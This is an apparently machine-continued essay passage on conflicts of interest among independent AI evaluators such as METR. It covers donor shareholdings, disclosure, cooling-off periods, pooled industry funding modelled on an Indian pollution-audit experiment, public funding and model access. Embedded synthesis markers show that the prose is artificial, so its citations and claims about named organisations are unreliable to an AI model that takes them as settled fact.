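
Political spending can also achieve very little. In 2022 a group that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked with Georgetown's security centre, in a congressional primary in Oregon. Flynn lost by a wide margin. The spending became an issue in the race, as voters wondered why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about their district.

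### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy for undisclosed stakes is to ask major donors to publish their AI holdings, perhaps in broad bands such as $10–100 million, and the dates they bought or sold. Evaluators could require this before accepting a grant. Outsiders could then see whether Tallinn or Schmidt still held a stake in a company their grantees were testing. The disclosure should also cover shares that donors have given to non-profits, or it would omit the Moskovitz and Tuna stake.

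Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and can make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough. Evaluators' readers are more expert than the participants in that study, but they also have no reliable way to work out how far to adjust for a donor's shares.

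Under a cooling-off period, an evaluator might have to wait a year before joining a company she had tested, or before testing a company she had left. This would remove most of the temptation to impress a future employer. It would also make it harder for METR to recruit, since people who understand frontier models often want to keep the option of working on them. American heart guideline panels have a less drastic rule. Bak-Coleman notes that a doctor with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI works but have others draw the conclusions.

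*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with one company's staff. A big accounting firm can do this easily, but an organisation of METR's size would soon run out of people. Each new team would also have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

Evaluators disagree about whether companies should pay them. METR refuses payment, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair payment, as in established industries. Payment from companies would make evaluators less dependent on donors with AI shares. But a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one.

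Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund instead of paying evaluators directly. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an evaluator's income, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share, but none could do so alone with a common fund. The four could still cut the fund together if they all disliked an evaluator's work, and under the proposal their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would set the fund up. Someone outside the industry would have to choose the evaluators for this to work well.

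An experiment in another field provides good evidence for that combination. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that the factories met the legal limit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues describe an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and faced surprise checks on their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. Surprise checks would also be harder to run on a judgement about catastrophic risk than on a pollution reading.

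Public money would let evaluators avoid relying on donors or AI companies. METR already gets some from Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how independent such evaluators should be. But governments have their own interests. They want AI companies to build in their countries, and they buy AI for their armed forces. A new administration can also abandon its predecessor's policy in a day, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. An evaluator funded by both public money and donations from people who own no AI shares would be safer than one that relied on either alone.

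None of these remedies gives evaluators access to the AI models they need to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls computing power, data and model access as well as funding. Its example is Kenya, which got access by taking part in an international exercise to test AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends written, multi-year terms for access. A law could go further and require companies to give access to evaluators approved by a regulator. The regulator could also read evidence that a company had redacted, such as the material missing from METR's November assessment, and tell the public whether that evidence supported the conclusions.
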